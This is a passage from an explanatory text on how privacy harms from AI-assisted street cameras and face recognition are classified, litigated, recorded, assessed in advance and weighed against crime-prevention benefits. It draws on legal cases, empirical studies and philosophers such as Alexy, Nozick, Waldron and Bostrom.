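Most residents would lose a little anonymity. If 500,000 of them would each pay €5 to keep it, the total loss is €2.5 million, but no one would hire a lawyer to recover €5. A leaked clip of a woman entering a clinic might cost her a job years later, when she can no longer trace the cause. An officer who looked up his former wife would tell no one. A wrongful arrest might happen next month or never. People who stay away from demonstrations leave no record, so researchers use experiments to estimate self-censorship.

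### Classifications of privacy harm

Instead of looking for a single definition of privacy, Daniel Solove's "A Taxonomy of Privacy" (2006) lists 16 activities that can cause privacy problems.

| Group | Activities |
|---|---|
| Collecting information | surveillance, interrogation |
| Processing it | aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion |
| Spreading it | breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion |
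| Invading someone's life | intrusion, decisional interference |

The city's plan involves surveillance, and identification whenever an officer searches for a face. If the city installed the cameras to manage traffic, searching the footage for suspects is a secondary use. If residents can't find out whether anyone has searched for them, that is exclusion, which means keeping people ignorant of what happens to their data. The list helps planners notice problems but does not measure how serious each one is.

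"Privacy Harms" (2022), by Danielle Citron and Solove, sorts the consequences of privacy violations into physical, economic, reputational and psychological harms, discrimination, damage to relationships, and harms to autonomy. Autonomy harms are the broadest type, covering manipulation, chilling effects and loss of control over one's data. The woman whose phone an officer secretly copied while she slept on a train lost control of her data, so on this view the officer harmed her as well as violating her rights.

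Critics can object that if every loss of control is a harm, proving harm adds almost nothing to proving the violation. Citron and Solove accept that harm matters when a lawsuit is meant to compensate someone, but they argue that courts should not require proof of it when the purpose is to deter companies from breaking the law.

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested Solove's list against real incidents to find out what AI changes. They took 1,049 cases from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI controversies, and read all 364 that had a privacy label. They discarded 21 that did not involve AI and 33 that posed no privacy risk to users. They also checked 69 unlabelled cases and added 11, for a total of 321. The researchers then decided which risks each incident involved, and whether AI had created the risk, made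 an existing one worse, or changed nothing important. Two of them independently coded the same 65 cases and agreed closely.

AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 incidents (92.8%). Surveillance appeared in 150, identification in 124 and aggregation in 49, and one incident could involve several. AI only made existing kinds of surveillance more extensive, but it created new kinds of identification, such as recognising people who wear masks. Eleven of the 12 risks in the final list come from Solove. The other is physiognomy, which means inferring things like personality or sexual orientation from a face or voice.

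Cases enter such a collection when somebody thinks AI did something wrong, so the 92.8% does not mean that AI worsens privacy in nearly all its uses. The cases also stop in August 2023, before AI agents could identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

### Who may sue

American and European courts have distinguished violations from harms in different ways. The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit reporting company whose software compared only people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report showed a possible match.

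Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such an alert in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period the court considered. The court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 people could seek damages for the false alerts. A false accusation that others read resembles defamation, which courts have long treated as a harm. The alerts about the other 6,332 people had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the risk that a business might later see one was not enough for damages. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that TransUnion had violated a right that Congress gave to each person, and that historically this was enough to sue.

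Under this decision, an American probably could not claim damages in federal court over a secret profile of them that nobody opens. State courts can be less strict. Illinois, for example, lets people sue over face scans taken without consent even if they suffered no further injury.

The GDPR provides compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a claim against Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data. A man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, and claimed €1,000. The court held that he had to prove damage and a causal link as well as a violation, but that national courts may not reject a claim because the damage is too slight. His claim would probably have failed under *TransUnion*, because the postal service had not passed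 the estimate to anyone.

Later in 2023, in a case about data hackers had stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage. It limited this in January 2024, in a case about an electronics shop that had given a customer's paperwork to a stranger and recovered it within about half an hour. The court ruled that if the stranger had learned nothing from the papers, the risk was purely hypothetical and the customer could not claim for it.

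Courts usually award small sums. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a person whose details strangers had harvested from Facebook. The leak affected roughly six million people in Germany, so compensating all of them at that rate would cost about €600 million, but few people will sue for €100. Court awards are therefore a poor measure of the total harm.

### Incident databases

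The AI Incident Database collects news reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. By November 2026, incident numbers had passed 1,800.

An incident can be one person's arrest or a pattern across the country. The AI Incident Database groups four entries on face recognition under *Wrongfully arrested individuals*. Three cover one person each (Kimberlee Williams, Robert Dillon and Alain Vizcay Osorio), and the fourth covers at least eight other people. An editor could likewise record all of Grok's sexualised images, at least 1.8 million, as one incident.

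Some harms also enter the database years late. Police arrested Williams in June 2021, but her entry (number 1476) was added after one dated January 2025 (number 896). Graphing cases by filing date would make her arrest look recent, while graphing them by arrest date would make the latest years look safer than they were, because many cases from those years are not yet known.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories. It typically records several hundred events a month, far more than the editors of the AI Incident Database do. The OECD distinguishes *incidents*, in which AI led to harm, from *hazards*, in which it plausibly could have.

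The classification can be badly wrong. In the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*, the AI-generated summary mentions three wrongful arrests, but the AI-generated explanation below it classifies the event as a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had reported any actual harm. One record does not show how common such errors are, but a count of incidents alone would miss these three arrests.

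The totals depend on several things besides harm:

recorded cases = uses of AI × share that cause harm × share that someone discovers × share that the database records

Suppose AI use doubles, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists discover twice the share of harmful cases. The number of harmful cases stays the same, but the recorded number doubles. The recorded number also leaves out secret searches that nobody discovers.

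Searching by label misses some of the privacy cases that are recorded. Lee and colleagues checked a sample of 69 of the 685 unlabelled cases and found privacy risks in 11. At that rate, about 109 of the 685 would involve privacy risks, and a search by label would find roughly three quarters of all the privacy cases. Because the sample was small, the number missed could plausibly be from about 60 to 180.

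Incident databases are most useful for learning how AI systems fail. To estimate how often the systems fail, researchers also need to know how often people use them. London's police, for example, publish both the number of false alerts from facial recognition and the number of faces scanned.

### Comparing countries

In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, built an index of AI surveillance covering 176 countries. He used public sources such as news articles and company websites to check whether each country had face recognition, "smart city" platforms or AI-assisted policing. At least 75 had one or more of these.

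Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index records whether a country has the technology, but not how many people it affects or whether its use is lawful. It found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. This difference is weak evidence of where surveillance does more damage, because democracies are often richer and their governments and newspapers publish more about what the police buy.

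Freedom House, an American democracy organisation, measures conditions more directly in *Freedom on the Net*. Its 2025 edition covers 72 countries. Researchers answer 21 questions about each country and score it out of 100, with up to 25 points for internet access, 35 for freedom from limits on content and 40 for users' rights. They then compare countries to keep the scoring consistent.

The question about state surveillance is worth only six points, so a government could start using language models to read everyone's posts and lose just a few points, at least until it began blocking websites or arresting people. The scores also rest on expert judgment, so a change of one or two points may mean little.

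### Assessing a plan in advance

Databases and indices can only describe a system after someone has used it. An impact assessment tries to predict its effects. The GDPR requires a *data protection impact assessment* when processing data is likely to create a high risk for people, and it specifically includes large-scale monitoring of public places. The law that covers police data has a similar requirement. For the street cameras, the assessment would go roughly as follows:

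1. The city describes the plan, including who can see the video, how long it keeps recordings and which company supplies the software.
2. It asks whether each function is necessary and proportionate. Counting a crowd, for example, does not require storing anyone's face.
3. It lists the risks to the people filmed and judges how likely and how severe each one is.
4. It chooses safeguards, such as blurring faces until an officer has approval for a search.
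5. If the risk is still high, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

The city must ask affected people for their views only "where appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which covers data protection and other rights, such as free assembly and equal treatment. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before using most kinds of high-risk AI, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them when circumstances change, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains.

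This duty, like the act's other postponed rules for high-risk systems, starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as the city's face searches. If the city installs the system before then and does not significantly change its design, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives it until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The Omnibus also lets organisations reuse parts of a data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to supply a questionnaire. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that this shortcut could narrow the new assessment to data protection. The city might then write at length about how securely it stores video but very little about demonstrations.

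The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a voluntary guide to assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its four parts are an analysis of the system and its setting, consultation with affected people, a detailed assessment of each possible harm, and a plan to reduce the harms and provide remedies. Users repeat the review as the system or its setting changes.

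HUDERIA has two strengths for assessing surveillance. It has assessors consider early on whether to use AI at all, and whether an existing method would solve the problem better. For the city, extra staff on Saturday nights might prevent more fights than software would. Assessors also consider what a system adds to the effects of similar systems. In *Bridges*, the British judges declined to add up small effects on many people, but a HUDERIA assessment could consider the combined effect of the cameras, plate readers and phone records.

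### Scoring the street cameras

HUDERIA rates a possible harm by its *scale* (how serious it is), its *scope* (how many people it affects and for how long), its *reversibility* and its *probability*. The first three make up its severity. Users of the guide choose their own scoring method. The scores below are invented, and 5 is always the worst.

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversing it | Probability |
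|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest someone after a false match | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Residents lose their anonymity in the street | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| People avoid lawful demonstrations | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The most urgent harm depends on how the city uses the scores. If it averages the first three scores and multiplies the result by the probability, lost anonymity comes first with 15, ahead of demonstrations with 10 and wrongful arrest with 6.7. If it multiplies all four scores, demonstrations come first with 108, followed by anonymity with 100 and arrest with 40. If it ranks harms by how badly they affect any one person, wrongful arrest comes first. Each rule is defensible, so an official who dislikes one result can choose another rule.

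Multiplying the scores also treats them as real quantities. A scope score of 1 might mean that ten people are affected, and a score of 5 might mean that all 500,000 residents are. The second group is 50,000 times as large, but its score is only five times as high. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such scoring can rank risks worse than chance would when the most severe risks are also the rarest, as is often true of wrongful arrests.

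An estimate in real units is easier to check. Suppose officers run 2,000 face searches a year and 5% of them return only innocent lookalikes. If officers accept a lookalike as the match in 10% of those searches, and then arrest 5% of the accepted lookalikes without further checks, the city can expect one wrongful arrest every two years. These figures are invented too, but the city could replace most of them with measurements from a trial. The loss of anonymity would be much harder to estimate this way, and describing it in words may be more honest than giving a number.

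### Whether assessments change decisions

The best recent evidence comes from *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, for which Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. Some said an assessment could stop a project. One adviser would end a project if all of it turned out to be high-risk, and another blocked activities whose risks were too high. Elsewhere, a project could go ahead while staff were still working on the safeguards, and the organisation accepted the risk in the meantime.

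Several of the professionals said that assessments often come as an afterthought, when changes are harder to make. Eleven of the 21 who discussed consulting the people affected said it rarely or never happened, and 10 of the 21 who discussed publication said organisations do not publish their assessments. Twelve of the 26 interviewees had no explicit standard for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Those who used scores typically multiplied impact by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5, and several interviewees considered such ratings subjective.

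An organisation can also avoid a full assessment at the start. One interviewee warned that if a form only asks whether a project uses personal data, staff can answer no even when it does. A form that asks about names or face scans is harder to get around.

Wairimu and colleagues recruited their interviewees through professional contacts and did not compare projects with and without an assessment, so the study cannot show how often assessments change decisions. The interviewees do assessments for a living and might be expected to praise them, so their criticisms are more convincing.

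Rights assessments are newer, and only five of the 26 had done one. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) concluded that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to rights. It based this on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*.

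An older comparison suggests that the assessors matter more than the form. In 2008 the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Both had the same legal duty to assess the effects on privacy, but the Department of Homeland Security, which had a privacy office with its own experts, produced a much more thorough assessment than the State Department.

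Critics mainly object that organisations assess themselves. The official who scores the probability of wrongful arrest at 2 may be the one who wants the cameras, and can lower the score to 1 by adding a training course. Publishing the method does not fully solve this. Canada's federal government makes departments fill in a public questionnaire about automated decisions, which produces an impact score. If a department's safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the score falls by 15%. A project with a raw score of 80% would drop to 68%, moving it from the highest of four impact levels to the second highest. The form's designers chose the 15% figure rather than basing it on a measurement of how much harm the safeguards prevent.

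Defenders of self-assessment reply that an outsider would know less about the system, and that writing an assessment makes managers find out what their organisation does with data. Courts can also check the result later, as the British judges did when they found the South Wales Police assessment deficient. These are good reasons for the organisation to write the first draft, but not for it to make the final judgement. One adviser in Wairimu and colleagues' study assesses cloud services for many organisations at once, and has used their combined bargaining power to secure independent audits of what suppliers do with the data.

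The city could make its assessment testable by publishing its predictions and having an outside auditor compare them with the results. If it predicted one wrongful arrest every two years and police made three in the first year, residents would know that the prediction was probably wrong. They couldn't check a probability rating of 2 against the arrests in this way.

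## Weighing the harms against the benefits

Suppose the city's auditor has counted the wrongful arrests the street cameras led to. To decide whether the cameras are worth having, the council also needs to know how much crime they prevent and how to compare that with what residents lose.

### What cameras and face recognition achieve

Researchers have studied ordinary cameras for much longer than face recognition. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations. Each compared crime before and after installation, in an area with cameras and an area without. The figures below come from a summary for British police, the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*.

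| What the studies measured | Crime compared with areas without cameras |
|---|---|
| All settings (76 studies) | 13% lower |
| Car parks (8) | 37% lower |
| Residential areas (16) | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres (33) | no statistically significant difference |
| Violent crime (29) | no statistically significant difference |
| Cameras that staff watched live | 15% lower |
| Cameras that nobody watched live | no statistically significant difference |

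These results are discouraging for a city that wants to stop fights in its centre, but they do answer the common objection that cameras just push crime round the corner. Of the 50 studies that checked, only six found this, and 15 found that crime also fell nearby, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*.

The last two rows suggest that AI could make cameras more effective, since software can watch every screen for much less than staff would cost. But the cities that paid people to watch may also have chosen better locations or sent officers faster, and the studies did not test software.

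Cities usually put cameras where crime is high or rising, which makes their effect hard to isolate. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2020) avoids much of this problem because Medellín, Colombia, allocated its cameras almost at random. Crimes and arrests both fell, and crime did not move elsewhere. The city had not hired more people to watch the screens and could not use the footage in court. The cameras must therefore have worked by making offenders think somebody might be watching, and the same belief can keep people away from a lawful demonstration.

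*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how surveillance cameras affected crime in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with a camera manufacturer nearby tended to install more cameras, whatever their crime rate, so the researchers used the manufacturers' presence to isolate the cameras' effect. Crime fell faster in cities with more cameras, at a cost of about $6,373 for each crime prevented. The estimate is valid only if having a manufacturer nearby does not reduce crime in some other way, such as by providing jobs.

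The best evidence on number plate cameras comes from a working paper that the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams describe in City Journal. They compared 216 US police agencies that had installed fixed cameras with about 1,800 others of similar size. Car thefts fell about 11% in the year after the first camera went live. Other property crime did not fall as much, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation. The share of thefts that led to an arrest rose by about 16%, but the rise began a few months before the cameras went live. Agencies often buy cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, and that campaign could explain some of the results. Flock Safety supplied the cameras and promotes the study in *Independent study vehicle thefts fell 11 after Flock cameras went live*.

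Earlier studies of plate readers found less benefit. In two randomised experiments, putting readers on patrol cars did not reduce theft. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* points out that in Buffalo, New York, a simple comparison showed less violent crime after police set up roadblocks with plate readers, but an analysis that adjusted for the seasons showed more violent crime.

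There is less evidence on face recognition, and none of the studies below assigned it at random. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) compared 268 cities whose police adopted the software at different times between 1997 and 2020. Homicide and other serious violence fell after adoption, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow. The cities that adopted it earliest had the largest reductions, which is a little surprising because early software worked badly on poor-quality pictures. Those cities may have differed in some other way, such as having more money for policing.

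Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that face recognition was associated with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. Because the study covers a single year, it is weaker evidence of cause than one that follows cities over time, but its finding makes it risky to assume the benefits come without unequal effects.

Bans on police face recognition offer another test, since crime should rise when police lose a useful tool. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, studied eight Massachusetts municipalities that introduced bans between 2019 and 2021. Most types of crime showed no significant change. Property damage rose and car theft fell, but a study that tests many types of crime will usually find a few differences by chance. The bans may also have changed little where police had rarely used the software.

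London's police have published more impressive figures for live facial recognition cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon. Police using the cameras made 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, one for every 35 minutes of operation, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The force also credits the cameras with a 10.5% fall in crime and a 21% fall in offences against women and girls, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*. The arrests, including that of a man wanted for rape, are a real benefit.

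The claim about crime is much weaker, because it compares the area only with itself a year earlier. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras would also have run for only about 101 hours, or 2% of the six months. Some deterrence may last after officers go home, but showing this would require a comparison with similar town centres. The force had not released its full evaluation when it announced the results, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The trial at London railway stations went worse. It cost £320,000, scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

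Finding missing people is probably the most popular use of face recognition. Police and child-protection organisations have used it to look for missing children and to investigate trafficking, though it makes more mistakes with the poor-quality pictures common in such cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Successes are hard to verify. In 2018 Delhi police reported that a trial had identified nearly 3,000 missing children in four days by comparing their photographs with pictures of children in care homes. A year later the Indian government told a court that the system could not even tell boys from girls. Some missing adults do not want to be found, such as a woman who has fled a violent husband.

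### What people would pay for privacy

Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect of a plan into money and recommends the plan if the gains exceed the losses. Privacy has no market price, so economists ask what it is worth to people. They can measure this as *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay to get something she lacks, or as *willingness to accept*, the least she would take to give up something she has. The two amounts should be close for a mug or a train ticket.

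*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested whether people would pay about as much to gain privacy as they would accept to give it up. Researchers at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh offered 349 women a gift card for filling in a survey. One card held $10, and nobody would link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. The other held $12, but the researchers would see what she bought. Some women received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, in effect selling their privacy for $2. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, in effect buying privacy for $2. Two further groups chose between the cards without being given one first.

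| What the shopper could do | Share who ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Keep the anonymous card or swap it | 52.1% |
| Choose, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Choose, with the identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Keep the identified card or swap it | 9.7% |

Every group had the same two cards to choose from, and the women were assigned to groups at random. If they had held a settled view of what privacy was worth, the four percentages would have been about the same. Instead, more than half seemed to value anonymity at over $2 when they already had it, and fewer than a tenth did when they had to buy it. Ordinary reluctance to swap explains part of the gap but not all of it, because the women who started with the $12 card were much more likely to keep it than those who started with the anonymous card. The experiment covered small purchases by shoppers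 in one mall, so the gap matters more than the $2 figure.

Later surveys also found a gap, often a bigger one. In 2019 Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein reported that the median American would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but demand $80 a month to give access to it. In a survey across six countries, Jeffrey Prince and Scott Wallsten found that people wanted an average of $8.44 a month to share their bank balance but only $1.82 to share their location.

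### How the choice of measure can reverse a verdict

Suppose the city's cameras cost €1.5 million to run and would prevent 1,000 crimes a year, each costing victims and the public €5,000. Each of the 500,000 residents would pay €5 a year to stay anonymous in the street, but would want €80 to give that anonymity up. These amounts are invented, though the ratio between €5 and €80 matches Winegar and Sunstein's survey.

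| | Using willingness to pay | Using willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the crimes prevented | €5 million | €5 million |
| Running cost | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Loss of anonymity | €2.5 million | €40 million |
| Result | gain of €1 million | loss of €36.5 million |

The two measures can lead to opposite recommendations for the same cameras and the same residents. Economists usually choose between them by asking who holds the right to begin with. If residents have a right to walk down the street unidentified, the city should use the amount they would accept as compensation for losing it. If the city has a right to identify anyone in public, it should use the amount residents would pay to remain unidentified. An analyst therefore has to decide who holds the right before starting the calculation, and can't use the result to decide it.

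Willingness to pay also depends on income. A cleaner who can spare €2 may care about her privacy as much as a surgeon who offers €200, so a city that relied on this measure would tend to put its cameras in poor districts. Willingness to accept can be too high because people may name a high price as a protest. Acquisti and his co-authors quote a suggestion by Shane Frederick, a professor of marketing, that sellers ask for a lot to signal that their dignity is not for sale. Someone who thinks dignity has no price could refuse any sum, and one such resident would make the total loss infinite.

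The gift-card experiment also suggests that surveillance can make its own harms look smaller when they are measured. Acquisti and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, give up more data for money, and then feel they have even less privacy. If officials surveyed a city's residents ten years after installing cameras, they might find that residents hardly minded them, and could mistake resignation for consent. People who feel watched may also be less willing to tell an interviewer that they are dissatisfied, as the survey experiment in Kazakhstan suggests. This makes it harder to interpret the link that Ma and colleagues find between denser cameras in China and greater satisfaction with the government.

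### What prices leave out

A person who sells her data often sells other people's as well. In an experiment published in 2017, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology readily gave away their friends' email addresses for a free pizza. The friends lost some privacy and received nothing in return. Buyers may also resell data, and *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* argues that research on the value of privacy has mostly ignored how resale affects people. AI adds another effect on third parties, because models infer facts about some people from what others disclose.

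Prices also leave out the benefits people get from others' privacy. Suppose 200 of the city's residents would organise a campaign against a corrupt mayor if the cameras could not identify them. A survey would record what those 200 would pay for their own anonymity, but probably not what the other 499,800 lose when nobody campaigns, because those residents would think only about whether they mind being on camera themselves.

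People who put a price on their data need some idea of the risk they are taking, but with AI they often cannot foresee it. Somebody who posted on a technology forum in 2013 had no reason to expect that an AI agent could one day identify them for a few dollars. The $1.82 a month for location is hard to take seriously as a measure of what people lose, because few respondents are likely to have thought about how much their movements reveal.

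Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that leaving out the numbers is worse, because officials then decide by anecdote. Mourtgos and Adams make a similar complaint about the debate over plate readers, where one side talks about rescued children and the other about police officers who stalk people. A city could work out a break-even point, which would keep much of the rigor of the analysis without claiming to know the price of privacy. In the example above, the cameras are worthwhile only if the average resident loses less than €7 a year. The council could publish that figure, describe the unpriced effects next to it, and let residents argue about whether €7 is too low. The calculation would still add everyone's losses together, so a plan could pass even if it ruined one person while giving 499,999 others a small benefit.

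### The proportionality test

Judges weigh harms against benefits without converting them to money. In Europe they first ask whether the law sets clear enough limits on what the authorities may do. They then apply a proportionality test, which for the street cameras would have four steps:

1. *Legitimate aim.* Preventing violence is a proper reason to limit a right. Finding out who attends opposition meetings is not. Governments rarely fail here, because they can nearly always name an acceptable aim.
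2. *Suitability.* The measure must help to achieve the aim. The city has a problem if it relies on the research on ordinary cameras, which found no clear effect on violence or in town centres. Many judges are lenient at this step and ask only whether the measure could help.
3. *Necessity.* No less intrusive measure may work as well. Opponents could propose better lighting and more staff. Cameras that came with several other improvements of this kind reduced crime by 34%, but that does not show what the improvements would do alone. The city could answer that staff cost more, and judges then have to decide whether a costlier measure counts as an alternative.
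4. *Balance.* The benefit must justify the loss. A plan to identify everyone in the city centre in order to catch people who drop litter would pass the first three steps if nothing else worked, and should fail here.

The first three steps mostly depend on facts, so better research could settle many disputes about them. The fourth depends on how much privacy and safety matter, and critics complain that judges can reach whatever result they like at that step.

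### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make the fourth step more rigorous. In the 2002 English edition of *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, he proposed this formula for a conflict between a right, i, and a competing aim, j:

W = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j)

I_i is the intensity of the intrusion on the right, and I_j is the harm to the aim if the state did not intrude. W_i and W_j are the abstract weights of the right and the aim, or how important each is in general. R_i and R_j are the reliability of the evidence about each. Intensity can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability can be certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1.

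Suppose privacy and safety have equal abstract weights, so that these cancel out.

| Intrusion on privacy | Benefit to safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| moderate and certain (2 × 1) | serious but only plausible (4 × ½) | 1: a tie |
| serious and certain (4 × 1) | serious but only plausible (4 × ½) | 2: privacy prevails |
| moderate and certain (2 × 1) | serious and certain (4 × 1) | ½: safety prevails |

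In a tie, Alexy would let the elected legislature decide. Research on benefits matters in court because, under the table, a moderate intrusion with a plausible benefit gives a city only a tie. The city could win outright if a good research trial showed that the benefit was real.

The main objection is that the numbers only record a judgment the judge has already made. A judge who thinks the cameras should go calls the intrusion serious and gets 2, while a colleague who thinks they should stay calls it moderate and gets a tie. The formula does not help them decide who is right. The result also depends on the choice of scale. If moderate and serious counted as 2 and 3 instead of 2 and 4, the tie in the first row would become 2 divided by 1.5, or 1.33, which favors privacy.

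Alexy can answer that he never meant the formula to replace judgment. It separates a vague disagreement into six smaller ones, so the two judges can see that they differ over intensity and not over the evidence. He chose a doubling scale because he thinks intrusions on a right become increasingly hard to justify as they deepen. This is a fair defence of the formula as a checklist, but it gives no reason to trust the final number. A court that listed the six assessments in words would lose very little.

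Others deny that privacy and safety can be compared. In 1988 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court said that balancing unlike interests was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". But people often choose sensibly between unlike things, such as a better salary and a shorter commute, though in those choices the same person usually bears the loss and enjoys the gain.

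### Rights as limits on weighing

Some philosophers think that certain rights should not be weighed against benefits at all. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin argued that a right would be worthless if the state could override it whenever most people would be slightly better off. On this view, rights trump ordinary arguments about the general welfare. The state may still limit a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe, but a modest fall in car theft would not justify searching everyone's messages.

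Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do, even to prevent more violations by others. Suppose the police could stop a gang from secretly copying the phones of 10,000 people, but only by secretly copying the phones of 1,000 innocent residents. Someone who wanted as few violations as possible would tell the police to go ahead. Nozick would forbid it because people are separate. He argued that there is no larger being called society that loses a little privacy and gains more in return, so the police would be using some people for the benefit of others.

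This view explains many people's discomfort with secret searches better than cost-benefit analysis does. But it requires a list of what people have a right against, which is hard to draw up for camera surveillance. If every camera scan of a face in the street violates a right, it is unclear why an officer may compare passers-by with a wanted poster. Risk is a bigger problem. A wrongful arrest violates a right, and any police force will make some, so a rule against imposing any risk of wrongful arrest would abolish the police. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say how much risk is acceptable, which probably requires weighing harms against benefits.

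Constraints therefore work best for acts that are clearly wrong in themselves, such as reading a person's messages without grounds for suspicion or punishing someone for peaceful protest. Some weighing of harms against benefits seems unavoidable for cameras used to count crowds or find stolen cars. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when the alternative is a moral catastrophe.

### Waldron on balancing liberty against security

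After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many politicians said that the balance between liberty and security had to shift. In "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), Jeremy Waldron argued that talk of balance hides several questions, though he did not deny that new dangers can justify new measures.

One problem is that a minority usually gives up most of the liberty while the majority gets most of the security. If everyone gave up some privacy and became safer, each person could decide whether the exchange was worth it. Waldron thought the unequal distribution made this an issue of justice between groups, which comparing total losses with total gains cannot capture.

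There is some evidence of this pattern for surveillance. *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) identified cameras in street images and found them concentrated in neighbourhoods where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities, even after adjusting for land use. According to the London Assembly's *Zoe Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, a report by a Green Assembly member found that police used live face recognition disproportionately in areas with larger Black, Asian and mixed populations. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) describes a geography of race and poverty in the use of plate readers, and attributes it to privatised surveillance and weak democratic oversight rather than isolated decisions about where to put cameras.

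Police forces reply that they put cameras where crime is high, and that the victims live there too. This is a good reply if the cameras work, since residents would then get the benefit as well as the intrusion. Whether they work has to be checked in each place, and the gains can be unequal within one neighbourhood. The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* reports that spending on cameras in China made local residents feel safer, but migrants felt safer only if they had strong social ties.

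Waldron also pointed out that taking liberty from citizens usually gives power to the state, and that civil liberties exist partly because states misuse power. Someone better protected from burglars may face more danger from the police, and an honest account would count that danger as a loss of security. Finally, he asked for evidence that a particular loss of liberty would produce more security. Frightened people may support harsh measures because they want the government to do something, whether or not it works. The 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon would need further analysis to meet Waldron's test.

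### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most radical case for surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this in advance. If anyone could have made them by heating sand in a microwave oven, cities might not have survived.

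The part of the argument that concerns surveillance runs roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it may at some point allow a small group or a single person to cause mass destruction cheaply.
2. Among billions of people, some would do it.
3. Punishment afterwards would not deter them all, and it may be impossible to prevent the discovery or defend against it.
4. In that situation, only a system that watched nearly everyone and intervened in time could protect civilisation.
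5. Saving civilisation would be worth the loss of privacy.
6. So in such a world, pervasive surveillance would be justified.

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculated that at about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of its income. Falling costs could therefore make constant surveillance of everyone affordable.

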